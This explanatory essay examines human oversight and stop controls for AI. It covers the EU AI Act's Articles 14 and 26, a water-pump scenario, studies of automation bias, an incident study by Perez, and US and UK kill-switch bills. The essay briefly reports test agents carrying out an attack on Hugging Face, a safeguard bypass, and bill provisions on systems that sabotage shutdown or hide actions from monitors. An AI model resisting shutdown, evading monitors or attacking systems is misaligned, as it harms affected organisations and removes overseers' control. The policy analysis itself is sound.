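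An ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so its supervision rules would not have applied to the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in July 2026, even if those tests had taken place in the EU.

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the article as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures in, specify them for the deployer to carry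 out, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the design must enable the supervisor to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
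- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item is a stop control, and it is better worded than many kill-switch proposals because it includes the state the system ends up in. But the Act does not define a safe state, and according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, it rarely settles who should press the button, when, or who is accountable if nobody does in time. EU trading rules are more exact, since they require firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately.

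Paragraph 5 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is supervision by approval, so a slow check only causes delay. The second person adds less protection if both see the same high confidence score from the software, because it may mislead them both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, and these authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

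### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers must also monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

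If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty falls on the organisation, and neither article places a duty on the individual supervisor. *EXPLORING ARTICLE 14 OF THE EU AI PROPOSAL* (2022) had criticised the Commission's draft for giving little emphasis to what overseers themselves must do. The omission has some merit, since a personal duty could make a supervisor liable for a failure she had no realistic chance of preventing.

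These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. An annotated text of *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted measures to speed up this work, aiming to have the main AI standards available by the end of 2026. Following the standard will be voluntary. But if the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

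Official guidance has also been slow. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act also requires it to write guidelines on applying requirements such as those in Article 14, but sets no date for them. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published its own non-binding guideline on Article 14.

### An AI system running a water utility's pumps

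Suppose a town's water utility buys an AI system that sets the speed of its pumps. The EU AI Act lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of water as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined safety components to include those whose failure would endanger people or property. The pump controller probably qualifies if its failure could burst a water main, but software that only recommends when to buy cheap electricity may not.

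The provider has to show the operator what the system is doing, explain its limits and give her a way to take control. It also has to work out how the system can halt safely. If the stop button shuts off the pumps, pressure in the pipes falls, fire hydrants may run dry and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. A better stop button would pass control to a simple device that holds the pumps at a moderate speed. The right speed depends on the town's pipes, so the provider needs information from the utility before designing the button.

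The utility then assigns a trained operator who has authority to use it. At night she also looks after the treatment works. At 2 a.m. a pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, and the AI system speeds up the pumps to compensate. A separate high-pressure alarm sounds, and an old main will burst 8 minutes later.

| Step | Operator also covers the treatment works | Operator only watches the pumps |
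|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 min | almost none |
| Diagnosing | 3 min | 3 min |
| Deciding and pressing stop | 1 min | 1 min |
| Slowing the pumps without a pressure surge | 3 min | 3 min |
| Time required | 9 min | 7 min |
| Margin | −1 min | 1 min |

The utility in the first column has a trained supervisor, a working stop button and complete logs, but the main still bursts. An authority could argue afterwards that the oversight was not "effective", or that the operator lacked the "necessary support". The utility could reply that it followed the provider's instructions and that the Act leaves staffing to the deployer, but no numerical standard in the Act would settle the dispute.

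| Matter | Fixed by the Act | Left to the provider or deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Crew size | Two people to verify a remote biometric match | All other staffing, and whether supervisors have other duties |
| Examination and licence | None | How to establish competence, and how often to check it |
| Drills | None | Whether anyone practises stopping the system |
| Authority | The supervisor must have it | Whether she must call a manager first |
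| Stop control | It must bring the system to a safe state, where appropriate | What that state is and how long it takes to reach |
| Response time | None in seconds or minutes | All of it |

The article sets no response time because it covers very different systems. The supervisor of a system that ranks job applicants can take a week, while the supervisor of one that controls pumps has minutes. No single limit would suit both. Regulators of reactors and trading firms could be more specific because they were writing for one kind of system. A standard or guideline for each industry could add the missing numbers, and a utility does not have to wait for one before timing its own operators.

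Public authorities cannot take over supervision during a fast incident. Perez points out that no authority may use the stop button that Article 14 requires. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply.

### Whether a named supervisor catches errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He concluded from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff when it fails. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and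 show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, with both subject to public review before adoption. Nuclear regulators already require such evidence before a safety case can rely on an operator.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. In an experiment reported in 2025, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

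Studies of automation bias go back to cockpit research. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid caught 97% of the same events. Students with the aid relied on it instead of checking the gauges, much as grid operators in Ohio in 2003 took the silence of their alarm system to mean that nothing was wrong.

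Expertise reduces the errors people make when an AI system gives them a wrong suggestion, but many errors remain. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. All were qualified doctors working in their own field, so a requirement for competence and training would not have excluded them.

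Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the same experiment by the Joint Research Centre found less gender bias in decisions made with the fair system. This suggests that a better system can reduce bias that a supervisor cannot. However, the finding supports the Act's requirements on data, testing and accuracy more than it supports Article 14, on human oversight.

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance on AI with procedures that made people think before agreeing, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's advice. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a deployer that values speed or its staff's goodwill may be tempted to remove them. The EU AI Act requires only that the system help supervisors "remain aware" of automation bias. Making supervisors aware of the bias is easier than changing a procedure, but there is less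 reason to expect it to work.

Another defence is that the supervisor is useful for more than catching errors. A rejected applicant can ask her for reasons, and she can report a pattern of bad decisions even if she misses individual cases. This is a fair defence of human involvement in hiring or lending, but it is weak for the water utility, where the supervisor's value depends almost entirely on whether she stops the pumps in time.

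The experiments tested people who received advice and made decisions outside an emergency, so they do not measure how well anyone uses a stop button. But a supervisor in an emergency also has to judge whether the system is wrong before she stops it, and she has less time than the radiologists had.

### Proposals to certify or license supervisors

If ordinary supervisors perform poorly, the law could require better-qualified ones. In Germany, technical supervisors of driverless vehicles already need a technical qualification, and in the US, people who monitor share-trading algorithms must pass an examination. There is no equivalent requirement for supervisors of AI in general, and the better-known proposals would license someone other than the supervisor.

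Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argued in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024) that AI engineers should become a licensed profession with its own education requirements and code of practice. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a senior commerce official who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both proposals would improve the system or the checks on its maker, but neither would test the operator on duty.

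There are also private certificates, such as the one in AI governance that the International Association of Privacy Professionals awards through a multiple-choice exam. It suits someone who writes a company's policies, but candidates can pass without ever having stopped a running system.

The argument for licensing supervisors is that a requirement of "competence" means little if nobody tests for it, and that a deployer under pressure to cut costs will judge its own staff generously. A licence would also give supervisors a reason to refuse a bad order, because they could lose the licence by following it.

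Economists have reason to doubt the value of licensing people who supervise AI. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it examined, and that it raised prices. This is evidence against requiring a licence for everyone who supervises AI. A licence for a narrow and hazardous job could still be justified, because most of the occupations studied were less dangerous than running a reactor and quality is hard to measure.

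It is also unclear what the examination would cover. A supervisor of hiring software needs to know about discrimination, while a supervisor of pumps needs to know about pressure surges. If the examination covered only what the two jobs have in common, it would leave out most of what either supervisor needs in an emergency. A licence for one system would be more useful, but it could go out of date each time the provider updated the model.

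Compulsory training is a weaker alternative, and California came close to adopting it. A 2025 bill, SB 833, would have required state employees who oversee AI in critical infrastructure to complete annual training in AI safety and risk management, but not to pass a test.

### How often harmful AI gets stopped

A competent supervisor still needs the legal power and the technical means to halt a system. Perez tried to find out which is missing more often, using 1,400 incidents from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately classify every incident under fixed rules, and he resolved disagreements by a set procedure. The models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and what could have stopped it.

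After Perez removed cases in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 incidents remained. In 972 of them (80%), nothing stopped the system. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241, and companies, regulators, courts or hosting services stopped it in the rest.

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

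| Type of incident | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

Overall, the study found that law was missing four times as often as technology. Technology was missing more often, however, for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Among agentic systems, 30 of 35 gaps were technical. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of agent that companies deployed in 2026. Its data also end before that summer's incidents.

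The classification is uncertain. Perez's rules counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps because they treated the missing duty to remove such content as the main gap. He acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and he reports no agreement figure for the split between law and technology. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

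Perez also counts decisions made after the harm as "stops", including Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Tempe and the grounding of the 737 MAX after its second crash. These decisions may have prevented later harm, but they belong to review rather than to supervision of the incident itself. The 80% figure therefore measures how rarely anyone halted a deployment, and someone must have prevented the original harm in an even smaller share of the incidents in this database. The database leaves out many successful interventions because nobody reports them.

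The 340 unused stops deserve more attention than the headline finding. In about a third of the incidents that nobody stopped, a new legal power or button would have made no difference unless somebody had been willing to use it.

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The Korean law lets the head of a central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam's law lets authorities order a suspension after a serious incident.

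### Shutdown laws in the United States

Montana's 2025 law on AI-controlled critical infrastructure requires only a reasonable risk management policy, though it has a reputation as a shutdown requirement. The original bill would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, but the legislature removed that requirement. The enacted text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), requires the deployer to write the policy "after deploying the system", so a water utility could switch on its AI controller before considering the risks.

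California's SB 833 was stricter. It would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor each AI system in real time and approve its actions in advance. If approval would substantially disrupt operations, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. That exception was sensible, since nobody can approve every change in pump speed. But it would have left the fastest systems with only periodic review, because the bill offered no middle option such as automatic limits.

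The state Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). An Assembly committee held it in committee on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). The bill's deadline for agencies to comply, 1 July 2026, had already passed. The two-year legislative session ended in August without the bill becoming law.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable single capabilities or shut a model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger. Such incidents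 would include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The company would carry out the order, and the government would have no shutdown mechanism of its own.

The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If regulators counted each model as a separate system, a new model would be exempt in its first months, when people knew least about it.

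Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies only to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to outside customers. The OpenAI agents behind the attack were in a test, and one of the models was unreleased. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the intrusion at Hugging Face was over within three days. A federal order could help only against a system that keeps causing harm for days or weeks. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the year.

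Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a similar doubt about speed in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), where he said it was very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also warned that a federal minimum could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the requirement and doing no more. That warning applies to any minimum standard, and it is weakest where companies currently have no duty. The doubt about speed is a stronger objection, but it is a reason to put the stop control and the authority to use it inside the company, which the bill partly does.

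The federal government has already forced one shutdown without a dedicated law. On 12 June 2026 it used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, with the last on 1 July, after the company trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had worried officials. Anthropic disputed that the danger justified the order. The episode suggests that a company can quickly switch off a model it hosts, and that it is harder to settle who may demand a shutdown, on what evidence, and what must happen before the model comes back.

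A hosted model is easier to stop than an agent, which may combine one company's model with another company's servers and a customer's passwords. Stopping an agent in one place can leave it running in another. Perez therefore wants a duty to maintain a stop at every point where someone could halt an agent, and emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on. He also wants fallbacks for services that depend on AI, in case it is shut down. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

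### Britain's rejected kill switch

In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises, which the American bills did not clearly require. Operators could have challenged an order in the High Court and resumed work only after taking steps to reduce the risk.

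Peers pressed for similar powers in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

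That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch to contain a model that attackers can use from abroad. It hardly weakens the case for being able to stop an AI system that runs British pumps or power lines from a British data centre, because a copy in another country does not control that equipment.

On 19 October the government put forward its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Members of the House of Lords had also proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute and a single regulator for cyber resilience, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, but the government was resisting the single regulator. The government's amendment would improve review after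 an incident but leave the operator to decide whether to stop a system.
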